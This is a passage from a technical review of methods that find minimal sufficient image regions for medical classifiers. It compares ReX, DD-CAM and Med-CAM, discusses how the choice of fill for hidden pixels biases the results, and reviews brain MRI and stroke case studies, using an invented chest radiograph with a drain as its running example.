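2. Hiding 1 and 2 changes the label, and so does hiding 3 and 4. The search therefore tries single parts and discards part 1.
3. With 2, 3 and 4 left, it tries larger groups again without success, returns to single parts and discards part 3.
4. Hiding either 2 or 4 now changes the label, so the search stops.

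This takes 11 runs, compared with 36 for hiding the parts one after another. In general, the number of runs for *M* parts grows at a rate between *M* log *M* and *M*².

Delta debugging and sufficient input subsets both guarantee that no single part of the region they return can be removed without losing the label. A smaller region inside it may still be enough if some pixels lower the label's score. Suppose the label requires a score of 5 and the pleural line alone scores 5. Adding half of a skin fold subtracts a point, but adding the whole fold subtracts nothing, so the line and the whole fold together also score 5. Hiding either half of the fold lowers the score to 4, and hiding the line lowers it to 0. No single part can be removed, even though the line alone would be enough.

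Delta debugging can stop at this point and return all three parts. The method of Carter, Mueller and colleagues keeps hiding parts after the score drops below the threshold. It hides one half of the fold, then the other, then restores the line and finds that the line is enough. They designed it this way because the score can fall and rise again during the search. But the method follows only one path through the subsets, so it can miss a smaller region elsewhere.

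*MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, aims for a truly minimal set of parts, returning one only after testing or ruling out every smaller set inside it. This relies on the assumption that adding parts never removes the label. The half-visible fold and many real images break that assumption.

#### What DD-CAM removes

DD-CAM removes a network's internal signals rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, it removes feature maps, which are grids of signals that each cover the whole image. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, it removes the signals for individual patches just before the last block of layers. Earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so removing one patch's signal does not remove everything that patch contributed.

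DD-CAM needs access to these internal signals. It averages and enlarges the ones it keeps to make a heat map. The guarantee applies to the signals, not to the pixels that the map highlights.

For networks whose feature maps contribute independently to the final scores, Khadka and colleagues test each map only once. This does not always give the same guarantee as the full search, although they say it does. For example, the invented radiograph without the drain scores 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. The search tests the parts in order: it keeps the line, keeps the lung because hiding it would leave 4 points, and discards the fold. It returns the line and the lung, which score 6 points, even though the lung is no longer necessary.

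Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM's maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around disease on 1,000 chest radiographs. On average, the highlighted area covered 69% of the box, but only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside it. The corresponding figures for Grad-CAM were 20% and 9%. This comparison helps show how well the maps can point a clinician to disease, but it is less useful for an audit, because an accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on chest drains should fall outside the radiologist's box.

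### ReX: splitting the image and testing combinations

Chockler and colleagues designed ReX so that it needs only the label. The search has six steps:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest hidden.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label. A rectangle that never makes a difference gets 0.
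4. Split a promising rectangle into four again and repeat, until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start again with a new random split, 20 times by default. Each piece shares its responsibility equally among its pixels, and ReX averages the results.
6. Hide the whole image, then reveal pixels from the highest responsibility down until the label returns.

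Suppose the first split divides the invented radiograph (without the fold) into quarters. The split cuts through the pleural line, leaving 3 of its points in one quarter and 2 in another. The third quarter contains the drain, and the fourth contains the rest of the lung. The label still requires 5 points.

Of the 15 combinations with at least one visible quarter, 10 keep the label. Eight of them contain the drain. The other two contain both parts of the line, with or without the lung. The responsibilities follow from these results:

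| Quarter | Points | Others to hide first | *k* | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper line | 3 | drain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lower line | 2 | drain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Drain | 6 | either part of the line | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rest of lung | 1 | never changes the label | – | 0 |

Chockler and colleagues also give a formal definition of responsibility that leads to a different ranking. A part's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. Here the drain would get 1, because it is sufficient alone, and each part of the line would get 1/2.

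By default, ReX then continues only with the smallest combination that kept the label. Here that is the drain's quarter, because the line needs two. The rest of this round therefore examines only the drain, even though the line is also sufficient to keep the label.

Another random split might cut through the drain and leave the line whole, and ReX would then narrow its search to the line, so it averages over many splits. But a compact cue is more likely than a long one to fit into a single rectangle, so the default setting probably favours compact cues. This could put a pleural line that runs along much of the lung at a disadvantage.

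When several regions are sufficient, the averaged map can have a peak for each of them. Revealing pixels in order of rank may then combine pieces of different regions. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. One region consists of the front tyre and a sliver of the rear tyre, although the rear tyre alone would have been enough. On a radiograph, a piece of the line and a piece of the drain could together reach the threshold, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the classifier needed both.

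This last step is also why ReX's region is sufficient but not always minimal. The last pixel revealed is necessary, since the classifier didn't return the label without it, but ReX never checks whether the earlier pixels are still necessary.

#### Cost and benchmark results

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of runs is at most on the order of 2^*s* × *n* × *N*, where *s* is the number of rectangles per split, *n* the number of pixels and *N* the number of random starts. Doubling the pixels doubles this bound but roughly quadruples the work of finding sufficient input subsets. In practice, ReX needs far fewer runs than the bound. If every split is even and one rectangle always keeps the label, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes seven rounds of splitting per start, or about 2,100 runs before the last step. Chockler and colleagues measured a total time of about 6 seconds per image.

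ReX was tested on four collections of ordinary photographs, and its regions are reported to average 3% to 5% of the image. That range fits two of the three classifiers, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, whose averages range from 2.9% to 4.3%. For the third, a vision transformer, the averages range from 14% to 22%. Region size therefore depends heavily on the classifier, and a hospital that replaced its classifier could get much larger regions for the same images.

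Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by revealing pixels in the order each method ranked them until the classifier returned the original label. ReX's regions were the smallest in every comparison. With ResNet50 on one standard collection, they averaged 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for LIME. A smaller region is not necessarily on the object. On another collection, where people had outlined the objects, 64% of ReX's region lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. The rest may be background that the classifier uses, or pixels that the search should have dropped.

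Another test used photographs with black patches added where they did not change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's region lay outside the patch. This is a useful check, and it shows that ReX mostly leaves out an irrelevant object, but it does not cover cases where an object such as a chest drain drives the label.

#### Very large images

Pathology slides can contain billions of pixels, so even a search whose computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels is too slow. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, start with 16 squares, hide each one separately, and split only those that lower the score enough when hidden. A second stage hides random combinations of larger areas. On slides of lymph nodes, the method needed a median of 176 runs and ranked tumour patches above other patches with an AUC of 0.949.

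This shortcut can miss important areas, as Danese and colleagues acknowledge. If either of two tumour spots is enough for a high score, hiding one changes little, so the search may never examine either closely. ReX reduces this risk by testing combinations of areas at each split. Danese and colleagues' method produces a heat map that ranks areas, and it does not look for the smallest set that keeps the label.

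### Training a network to draw the mask

A second neural network can also produce the mask. Dabkowski and Gal trained one on many images so that it could produce a mask for a new image immediately. Med-CAM, by Suhail and colleagues, instead trains a new network from scratch for every image, so the network learns nothing from other patients. It is a U-Net, a type of network that turns one image into another of the same size. Med-CAM is closer to Fong and Vedaldi's approach, but they use gradient descent to adjust the mask directly, while Med-CAM uses it to adjust the weights of the network that produces the mask.

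Training takes a few seconds per image and requires the classifier's gradients and internal signals. It reduces a weighted sum of seven terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Activation matching | differences between the classifier's internal signals for the original and the masked image |
| KL divergence | changes in the confidence given to each label |
| Cross-entropy | confidence below 100% in the original label |
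| Area | visible pixels |
| Binarisation | mask values between 0 and 1 |
| Total variation | differences between neighbouring mask values |
| Robustness | confidence below 100% in the original label when random content replaces the hidden part |

Minimizing the sum does not guarantee that a mask is minimal or that it preserves the diagnosis, although Suhail and colleagues claim both. The sum balances a small area against the other terms, so a smaller region may exist, and a mask can lose the label if the reduction in area outweighs the penalty. Running the classifier once more would show whether the label changed, but the procedure does not test whether any part of the region could be removed without changing it.

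Med-CAM was tested on images of breast tissue, skin lesions, brains and retinas. On skin lesions, the masks followed the outline of the lesion closely, while Grad-CAM's maps spread into the surrounding skin and hair. On a healthy brain scan, the mask highlighted the outer edge and the centre of the brain, which does little to explain why the scan is normal.

#### Why the confidence rose

The classifiers' average confidence rose from 85% to 96% for breast tissue and from 75% to 93% for skin lesions when they received only the masked images. Suhail and colleagues present this as a sign that Med-CAM isolates the diagnostic evidence.

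A region can score higher than the full image, because hiding pixels that count against a label, such as those showing a skin fold, raises the label's score. Chockler and colleagues saw this with ReX, even though it does not try to maximise confidence. When they revealed the pixels of photographs from one collection in order of rank, ResNet50's confidence averaged 1.22 times its value for the full photographs. But a doctor may need to see the pixels that count against a diagnosis, and higher confidence without them doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

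Med-CAM's training also rewards high confidence directly. The KL term is lowest when the confidence stays at its original value *p*, but the cross-entropy term is lowest at 100%. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at a confidence of (1 + *p*)/2, which is 92.5% for an original confidence of 85%. The robustness term pushes the confidence even higher.

Suhail and colleagues give relative weights only for groups of terms. If those weights apply to each term in a group, and the mask can reach any confidence with either background, the best compromise is a confidence of 95% for breast tissue and about 94% for skin lesions. They report 96% and 93%. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the training objective could produce a rise of this size without any better medical evidence.

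Networks can be very confident about fragments that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in small photographs of animals and vehicles, choosing them by the slow search described earlier. Three networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident in their labels for these fragments than for the full photographs. One network classified the fragments chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on the same fragments, so the selection suited one particular network.

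Med-CAM's masks are smoother than these scattered pixels, and the robustness term discourages masks that work on only one background, so they may be less closely fitted to one network. It would help to test the masked images on a second classifier trained on the same data, and to train masks for a wrong diagnosis and see how high the confidence goes. If Med-CAM could make the classifier label a harmless mole as a melanoma with 93% confidence, the original rise in confidence would be a poor measure of the evidence in the image.

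Med-CAM trains the mask to support whatever label the classifier gives, and the four classifiers mislabelled 11% to 21% of their test images. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come with a sharply outlined region and a higher confidence than before, both of which might reassure a clinician.

Suhail and colleagues do not report how large the masks were, how often the label stayed the same or whether a second training run gave the same region. They compared Med-CAM with Grad-CAM only by eye, on skin lesions, and did not measure overlap with doctors' outlines. They also did not test a classifier with a known spurious cue or ask clinicians to use the results. The pictures make Med-CAM look promising, but they do not justify using it to check individual diagnoses.

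The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needs from the classifier | Cost per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | gradients | 300 steps | none |
| Soft mask with a budget (Trędowicz and colleagues) | gradients | 5 to 49 seconds | none |
| Sufficient input subsets | score | about *p*²/2 runs for the first region | sufficient; no single pixel is dispensable |
| DD-CAM, full search | internal signals | about 2 seconds | internal signals are sufficient, and none is dispensable alone; nothing about pixels |
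| ReX | label | about 6 seconds | sufficient |
| Med-CAM | gradients and internal signals | a few seconds | none |

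## What replaces the hidden pixels

Changing the fill can move a minimal region to a different part of the image. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and applied it to a classifier that distinguishes stroke patients' brain scans from those of healthy people. The regions lay close to the stroke damage when they filled the hidden parts with zeros, but elsewhere in the brain when they used patches of a healthy scan. When they used the average brightness of the patients' scans, the search gave no result they could interpret.

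The test was small, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may rely on a complex set of brain regions. But the patients' scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another. The researchers aligned all the scans to a common template to reduce differences between sites, but the classifier could still have learned to tell the collections apart. In that case, the healthy fill exposed a spurious cue that the zeros had concealed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

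The invented radiograph shows how a fill can have this effect. The pleural line is worth 5 points, the drain 6 and the rest of the lung 1, and the label requires 5. Hidden parts have so far scored 0. Suppose instead that a fill changes the total by a fixed amount whenever any of it is in the image:

| Effect of the fill | Minimal sufficient regions | Minimal necessary regions |
|---|---|---|
| none | line; drain | line + drain |
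| −1 point | drain; line + lung | line + drain; drain + lung |
| +4 points | line; drain; lung | line + drain + lung |

All three rows use the same patient and classifier. With the fill that subtracts a point, the pleural line is no longer sufficient alone. With the fill that adds four points, a stretch of ordinary lung is sufficient for "pneumothorax", and only hiding the whole image removes the label.

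### Images the classifier has never seen

Real fills can shift scores because a classifier trained on whole scans has not seen blacked-out or blurred patches. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters, using text classifiers. "Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data. If the training data contain no blanks, the classifier cannot learn from them how to respond to one, so its response depends largely on accidents such as the random weights it started with. The explanation then partly reflects those accidents, when people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

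*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on everyday photographs by blacking out small square patches and running ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network's labels shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the photographs. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels had little to do with what was still visible. Filling the patches with the average colour or with random colours caused similar problems. Blurring caused fewer, but it also hid less, because people could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over.

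The fill also changed the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores patches by hiding random combinations of them, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches under any two colours matched hardly more often than randomly chosen patches would.

They also tested Fong and Vedaldi's method, which adjusts a soft mask. Blacking out the patches it ranked highest changed the label no faster than blacking out random patches. This does not prove that the masks were worthless, because the test has the same flaw as the method. If black squares change the label wherever they fall, the test cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

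The problem should be worse for sufficient regions than for necessary ones. A necessary region is often small, so hiding it leaves most of the image intact. But to test a sufficient region that covers 4% of an image, a tool has to replace the other 96%. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, covering part of a freight car in a photograph with a grey patch lowered the classifier's score from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003.

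Unfamiliar images can also make a search look more successful than it is. Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of words that preserved a classifier's confidence. On one collection of sentence pairs, a random search found words that left the classifier about 1.5 percentage points more confident than the full text did. When they trained classifiers on texts with hidden words, so that gaps were familiar, the same search found words that lowered confidence by about 15 points. No other collection showed such a large change. Med-CAM's higher confidence on images masked with blank or random backgrounds could have a similar cause.

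#### The same bias in medical images

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the problem in a brain scan classifier. The classifier correctly labelled a scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they put black patches over irrelevant parts, even though the tumour was still visible. Across the collection, the errors tended towards "healthy", even when the researchers left uncovered the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be.

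For this classifier, a search for necessary regions could return harmless tissue, since blacking it out removes the label. A search for sufficient regions would tend to return more than the tumour, because the visible part has to outweigh the effect of the black pixels. A doctor could mistake the extra area for disease.

#### Making the classifier used to gaps

Changing the classifier or how it runs can reduce the bias. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches blacked out, and hiding patches then changed far fewer labels. Hase and colleagues found that similar training improved accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 percentage points but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. However, a retrained classifier's minimal regions may not apply to the original classifier, and a hospital cannot retrain a product it has no access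 to.

Vision transformers offer another option because they process an image as separate patches, so a program can leave some out without filling the gaps. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which transformers kept the right label and ResNet-50 did not. However, the patches are coarse for a radiograph. In Jain and colleagues' networks, each was 16 pixels wide, a fourteenth of the image's width, so one patch could contain a piece of pleural line, a piece of drain and a rib.

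Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct its output, rescaling and shifting its scores until its labels for partly hidden images match its labels for whole ones as closely as possible. This takes little computation and often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining. However, the resulting explanation describes the classifier and the correction together. For a classifier with a single score, rescaling and shifting amounts to setting a different threshold for masked images, which can change the minimal regions.

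### On a radiograph, black means air

X-rays pass easily through air, so air looks dark on a radiograph. A black patch over healthy lung can therefore resemble a pneumothorax, and hiding tissue can add evidence for the disease, as the fill that added four points did. In the extreme case, the classifier labels a completely blank image as pneumothorax, so the sufficient region is empty. White patches are no safer, because they can resemble fluid or bone, which look pale.

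It is often unclear which colour a paper used. Many programs subtract the average brightness of the training images before running the classifier, so a fill of "zero" is black if applied before that step and mid-grey if applied after it. Navaratnarajah and colleagues note that their zeros do not in general correspond to black.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, examined the problem with Integrated Gradients, a heat map method that compares the image with a reference image. The reference plays the role of the fill. The method gives each pixel an importance of

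(pixel − reference) × average gradient on the way from the reference to the image

A black pixel compared with a black reference gets an importance of exactly zero, no matter how much the classifier relies on it. When darkness is the sign of disease, an explanation that uses a black reference leaves it out. Geiger and colleagues name pneumothorax as a condition that may show as something missing.

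They tried several references on chest radiographs and measured how much of the total importance fell outside the outlined disease:

| Reference | Importance outside the disease |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 94% |
| Black | 92% |
| White | 90% |
| Blurred original | 87% |
| Generated healthy version of the same image | 85% |

The generated reference did best, but it improved only slightly on blur, and most of the importance still lay outside the outlined disease. Some of that importance may be accurate, since a classifier can use cues outside the outline.

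Geiger and colleagues hid pixels to test whether classifiers depended on the disease. They took a heat map, deleted everything outside the outlined disease, and hid the remaining pixels in order of importance. If the classifiers depended on the disease, their confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not on radiographs, brain scans or pressure recordings from the gullet. Either the classifiers used other parts of the image or the edits themselves drove the confidence, and the researchers say their experiment cannot separate the two. They therefore declined to use hiding tests to measure whether their heat maps were medically faithful.

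### Painting in healthy tissue

A more natural way to hide a tumour is to replace it with how healthy tissue would look there. Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, did this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. They trained it only on healthy images, expecting it to rebuild a diseased image as a healthy one. They then searched for the area where swapping in the healthy version changed the classifier's result. On retinal scans and brain scans with lesions, this gave better explanations than four established methods and other ways of replacing pixels.

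Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, filled holes in mammograms with tissue generated by a network whose layers calculate only from visible pixels. Each layer fills in the rim of the hole, and the next treats that rim as visible, so the hole closes from the edge inwards. They trained the network on healthy mammograms with up to 400 small holes in each. To find a necessary region, they adjusted a soft mask for 100 steps, much as Fong and Vedaldi did.

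They first checked the painter by repainting parts of the test images:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 |
| Healthy tissue repainted | 0.88 |
| Masses repainted | 0.83 |

Repainting healthy tissue barely changed the AUC, as a good fill should. But the AUC would also have stayed the same if repainting had lowered every score equally, which could push some images below the threshold and change their labels. Counting the changed labels would have been a stricter check.

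The AUC of 0.83 is surprisingly high, because it should have fallen to about 0.5 if the masses had been the classifier's only evidence and the painter had removed them completely. The painter may have left traces of the masses, or the classifier may have used something else, such as differences between the image sources. The mammograms with masses came from a curated subset of an older collection, and the healthy ones came from the older collection itself. Major and colleagues treat the drop in AUC as a sign that the painter works and do not investigate what the classifier was still using.

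Their regions were on average 137 pixels from the marked masses, in images of 576 by 448 pixels. They compared this with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and with a simple gradient heat map:

| Method | Average distance from the mass | Share of the breast covered |
|---|---|---|
| Painted tissue | 137 pixels | 2% |
| CAM, top half of the map | 200 pixels | 43% |
| CAM, top tenth | 144 pixels | 10% |
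| Gradient map, top half | 164 pixels | 50% |
| Gradient map, top tenth | 166 pixels | 10% |

The painted method was closer in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant. But the gain over the top tenth of CAM was only 7 pixels, and a distance of 137 pixels is nearly a quarter of the image's height. A radiologist who treated these regions as the position of a mass would often look in the wrong place. Major and colleagues also left out blur and noise as fills because they considered them unsuitable for medical images, so their results cannot separate the effect of the painted tissue from that of the search.

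#### From mammograms to chest radiographs

The search took about 27 seconds per mammogram. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, trained a second network to draw the region in one step, processing 75 mammograms per second. Repainting diseased areas lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.86. The method found 45% of the masses, compared with at most 28% for Grad-CAM and 30% for a gradient map. The boxes had to overlap by only an eighth of their combined area, which is a lenient standard.

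Lenis and colleagues also tried chest radiographs, with a tuberculosis classifier and a test set of 52 healthy and 52 diseased patients. Repainting healthy tissue changed the AUC from 0.89 to 0.88, and the regions covered about 6% of the image. Nobody had outlined the disease in these radiographs, so they could not repaint it or measure whether the regions were in the right place. The experiment shows that the painter has little effect on a radiograph classifier on average. It did not measure whether the regions help a doctor find tuberculosis, and it did not involve pneumothorax or drains.

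Inpainting models have improved since then. Santos (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, reviews 60 studies of diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and ranks them as the leading method for filling gaps in medical images. Most of the work is on MRI and CT. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) uses a diffusion model to paint healthy tissue over marked lesions, but it does this to create training images rather than explanations. For tissue slides, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, used a diffusion model to test heat maps by painting over the highlighted areas. They report that this raised such tests' precision in predicting a heat map method's performance from 42% to 71%.

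### One opaque model to explain another

The main objection to filling hidden pixels with generated tissue is that it uses one network nobody fully understands to explain another. If the label changes, the cause may be the loss of the original tissue or the generated tissue that replaced it. Some generators also use the classifier's own score to steer the image towards "healthy". Geiger and colleagues recognise that this risks circularity, and they included a generator that works without the classifier to rule it out.

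An inpainting model can also introduce the correlation an auditor is looking for. If it is trained on ordinary hospital radiographs, in which drains and pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) tend to appear together, it might fill in a collapsed lung around a piece of drain. The classifier would then output "pneumothorax" because of the generated lung, and the drain would look sufficient when it was not. Training the model only on images of healthy people avoids this, but those images may include no drains, so what it would generate around one is unpredictable.

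Even without drains, inpainting around a small visible region is difficult. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainting model removed birds from photographs convincingly, but when they kept the bird and had the model replace the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. This is a good reason to use inpainting for necessary regions, as Uzunova, Major and Lenis all did. For a sufficient region, it is safer to generate a complete healthy version of the patient's image and insert the region into it, which is close to what White and colleagues did with pleural effusion.

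The reply to the objection is that a crude fill also involves assumptions. Using one can mean testing the classifier on a chest with a black rectangle in it, which no real patient has. Crude fills can also fail to hide the object. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, of which a classifier had named 92.3% correctly, and covered the birds. The classifier still named 26.4% correctly after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after painting and 4.4% after adding noise. Accuracy fell most with noise, but noise also looks the least like a real photograph, so some of that drop may be due to the edit itself rather than the loss of the bird.

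Realistic content can also disrupt a classifier more than other replacements do. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words, and substituting plausible words often left the classifier more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the best alternative did. A plausible word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so this result may not apply to replacing hidden pixels with healthy tissue.

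On balance, inpainted tissue is the better fill for testing whether a suspected finding is necessary to the classifier's decision, if someone has tested the inpainting method on healthy areas of the same kind of image. Nobody has shown that it is better for finding the smallest sufficient region on a chest radiograph. A plain fill is still useful there because anyone can reproduce it exactly and see what it added to the image.

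### Repeating the search with other fills

Since no fill is neutral, the practical safeguard is to use several and see what survives. For a radiograph, these could be black, mid-grey, blur and painted tissue:

1. Run the classifier on each fill alone. If the blank image already has the label, that fill cannot be used to look for sufficient regions.
2. Hide areas that doctors agree are irrelevant and count how many labels change. A fill that changes many of them is unsuitable.
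3. Search with each remaining fill, and repeat each search from a different random start.
4. Test every region found with one fill under all the others.

Repeating the search in step 3 shows how much the regions vary when the fill stays the same. Trędowicz and colleagues' regions varied noticeably between random starts, so a similar difference between two fills would be little evidence that the fill matters. Step 4 is needed because a search with black may return the drain and a search with grey the pleural line, even though both regions work with both fills.

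With a fast method such as ReX, which takes about 6 seconds per search, four fills and two starts would take under a minute per image, plus the time for painting. That is easy in an audit and possible, if inconvenient, when a doctor is checking a single prediction.

Even these checks can favour a spurious cue. In the invented radiograph, the drain scores 5, 6 and 10 points under the three fills and keeps the label each time. The pleural line, which is the sign of disease, scores 4, 5 and 9 and loses the label once. An auditor who kept only the regions that passed every test would therefore keep the drain and discard the pleural line.

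## Case studies on brain scans, endoscopy and skin images

The most detailed comparison of explanation tools on a real diagnostic label concerns brain tumours. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) ran ReX, Grad-CAM and three other tools on a classifier that labels slices of brain MRI scans "tumor" or "no tumor" with an accuracy of about 91%. The slices came from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, at five US institutions. A radiologist had outlined a tumour in 1,370 of the 3,929 slices. The classifier missed the tumour in 118 of these, which the researchers excluded because they wanted to explain the label "tumor".

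ReX and LIME return a region directly. The other three tools return heat maps, so Blake and colleagues revealed pixels from the highest-ranked down until the classifier returned "tumor". All five tools therefore produced sufficient regions, though not necessarily minimal ones. The researchers compared each region with the radiologist's outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0 when the areas do not overlap and 1 when they match exactly.

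| Tool | Average Dice | Average number of separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

ReX ranked first even though it uses only the classifier's labels, while Grad-CAM uses the network's internal signals. But its lead was modest, and scores varied widely between slices, with standard deviations of 0.20 for ReX and 0.22 for Grad-CAM. Neighbouring slices from one patient also look alike, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of slices. A later version of the study, *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (2024), describes the two tools as comparable, which is the safer reading. Neither version reports the size of the regions, so their sizes cannot be compared with those that Chockler and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs.

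### Why most of the tools failed

Blake and colleagues mostly used default settings, which suit ordinary photographs. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and against any background, but brain slices all have much the same shape, position and brightness.

RISE's default settings suited these brain scans poorly. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. Here each copy hid only about 10% of the slice, and 77% of the copies kept the label "tumor", so nearly every pixel looked important. The random masks also almost never covered the front of the head, so RISE often returned that region because it had hardly ever tested the classifier without it. Blake and colleagues used the same masks for every slice, which repeated the error throughout the experiment. They expect a different random seed would have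 moved the error elsewhere.

LIME divided each slice into about 40 segments, most of them larger than the relevant anatomy. It hides a segment by filling it with the segment's average brightness, which changes little in a fairly uniform brain slice. SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for the label, returned about 12 scattered pieces per slice. The tumour was among them, but a doctor would have to check the others too. For some slices SHAP returned nothing, because none of its blurred copies changed the label.

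Grad-CAM usually found the tumour but also marked small, separate areas elsewhere in the head. ReX sometimes cut a tumour off along a straight line. In this experiment, ReX's last step placed a square over the highest-ranked pixels and moved or resized it until the classifier gave the original label again, so it could stop while part of the tumour was still outside the square.

Some of these problems come from settings that a user could change. For example, RISE might have done much better with masks that hid half the slice. The experiment is a fair test of what a hospital would get if it installed and ran the tools without changing the settings, but a weaker test of the methods themselves.

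### Agreement with doctors and faithfulness to the classifier

A region with a high Dice score looks right to a radiologist but may not explain the classifier's decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which concerns tissue slides, distinguishes these properties. An explanation has *causal validity* if the highlighted features influence the model's prediction, and *causability* if an expert can match them to recognised signs of disease. For example, a pathologist may approve of a map that highlights a sieve-like pattern of glands, but the map is misleading if hiding the pattern leaves the prediction unchanged.

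Blake and colleagues explicitly assume that a better explanation agrees more closely with a clinician's. This is reasonable if the classifier recognises tumours by looking at them, but an audit is supposed to find out whether it does. Some of the regions lay on the patients' eyeballs, and the researchers concluded that the classifier was treating eyeballs as signs of cancer, perhaps because eyeballs and tumours both have sharp edges. ReX returned some of these regions, and each one lowered its score, although an auditor would learn more from a region on an eyeball than from another one on a tumour. A program trained to outline tumours would score best in this comparison without running the classifier.

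A region outside the outline can also be a medically sound explanation. Blake and colleagues point out that a tumour can distort the brain's fluid-filled ventricles some distance away, so a slice can show signs of a tumour that it does not contain. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that their classifier had to ignore such signs because it learned from separately labelled slices.

Dice also penalises minimality. A region wholly inside a tumour that covers 27% of it has a Dice coefficient of about 0.42, the same as ReX's average. If the classifier needs even less of the tumour, a better search will find a smaller region and get a lower score. Blake and colleagues count the regions with straight edges as faults because a larger region would match the outline better, but if the smaller region keeps the label, it is closer to the definition of a minimal region.

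They also propose a measure of their own, the penalised Dice coefficient:

(closeness + size ratio + Dice) / 3

Closeness is 1 when the centres of the region and the tumour coincide, and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. The size ratio is the smaller area divided by the larger. ReX averaged 0.55 and Grad-CAM 0.41. But a region can miss the tumour completely and still score higher than ReX's average. If it has the same area as the tumour and its centre is a tenth of the maximum distance away, it scores (0.9 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.63. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians still need to validate the measure.

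The tools often disagreed about the same slice. Blake and colleagues attribute this entirely to the tools because the classifier was the same each time. This does not follow, because one image can have several sufficient regions, and every region in the comparison had kept the label. However, Kelly and colleagues later found no image with more than one sufficient region in the same collection of scans. Both results could be right if the tools' regions overlapped or if the fills differed, but neither paper resolves this.

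Running the classifier once more on each slice, with the outlined tumour hidden, would have helped. If the label stays, something outside the tumour is sufficient for it, and a tool that highlights the surroundings may be accurate. If the label disappears, the tumour is necessary, at least with the fill used to hide it, and a highlighted region far from the tumour is more suspect.

Researchers can also simulate a disease whose signs they know. Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, altered brain scans by shrinking the white matter of the cerebellum or deforming the right ventricle, and trained a classifier to detect the altered scans. They could then check explanations against the changes they had made, without a doctor's outline. Their explanations are altered images, but the same design would suit minimal regions.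 The classifier could still rely on traces left by the editing, so researchers can't be sure it uses the features they planted.

### Stroke: a region away from the lesion

In the 3D ReX study by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, the regions moved away from the stroke damage when the fill changed, which shows how hard it is to interpret a region in the wrong place. The researchers trained the classifier on scans from 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, holding back a tenth of them for testing. On those 124 people, it had an accuracy of 97% and an AUC of 0.99.

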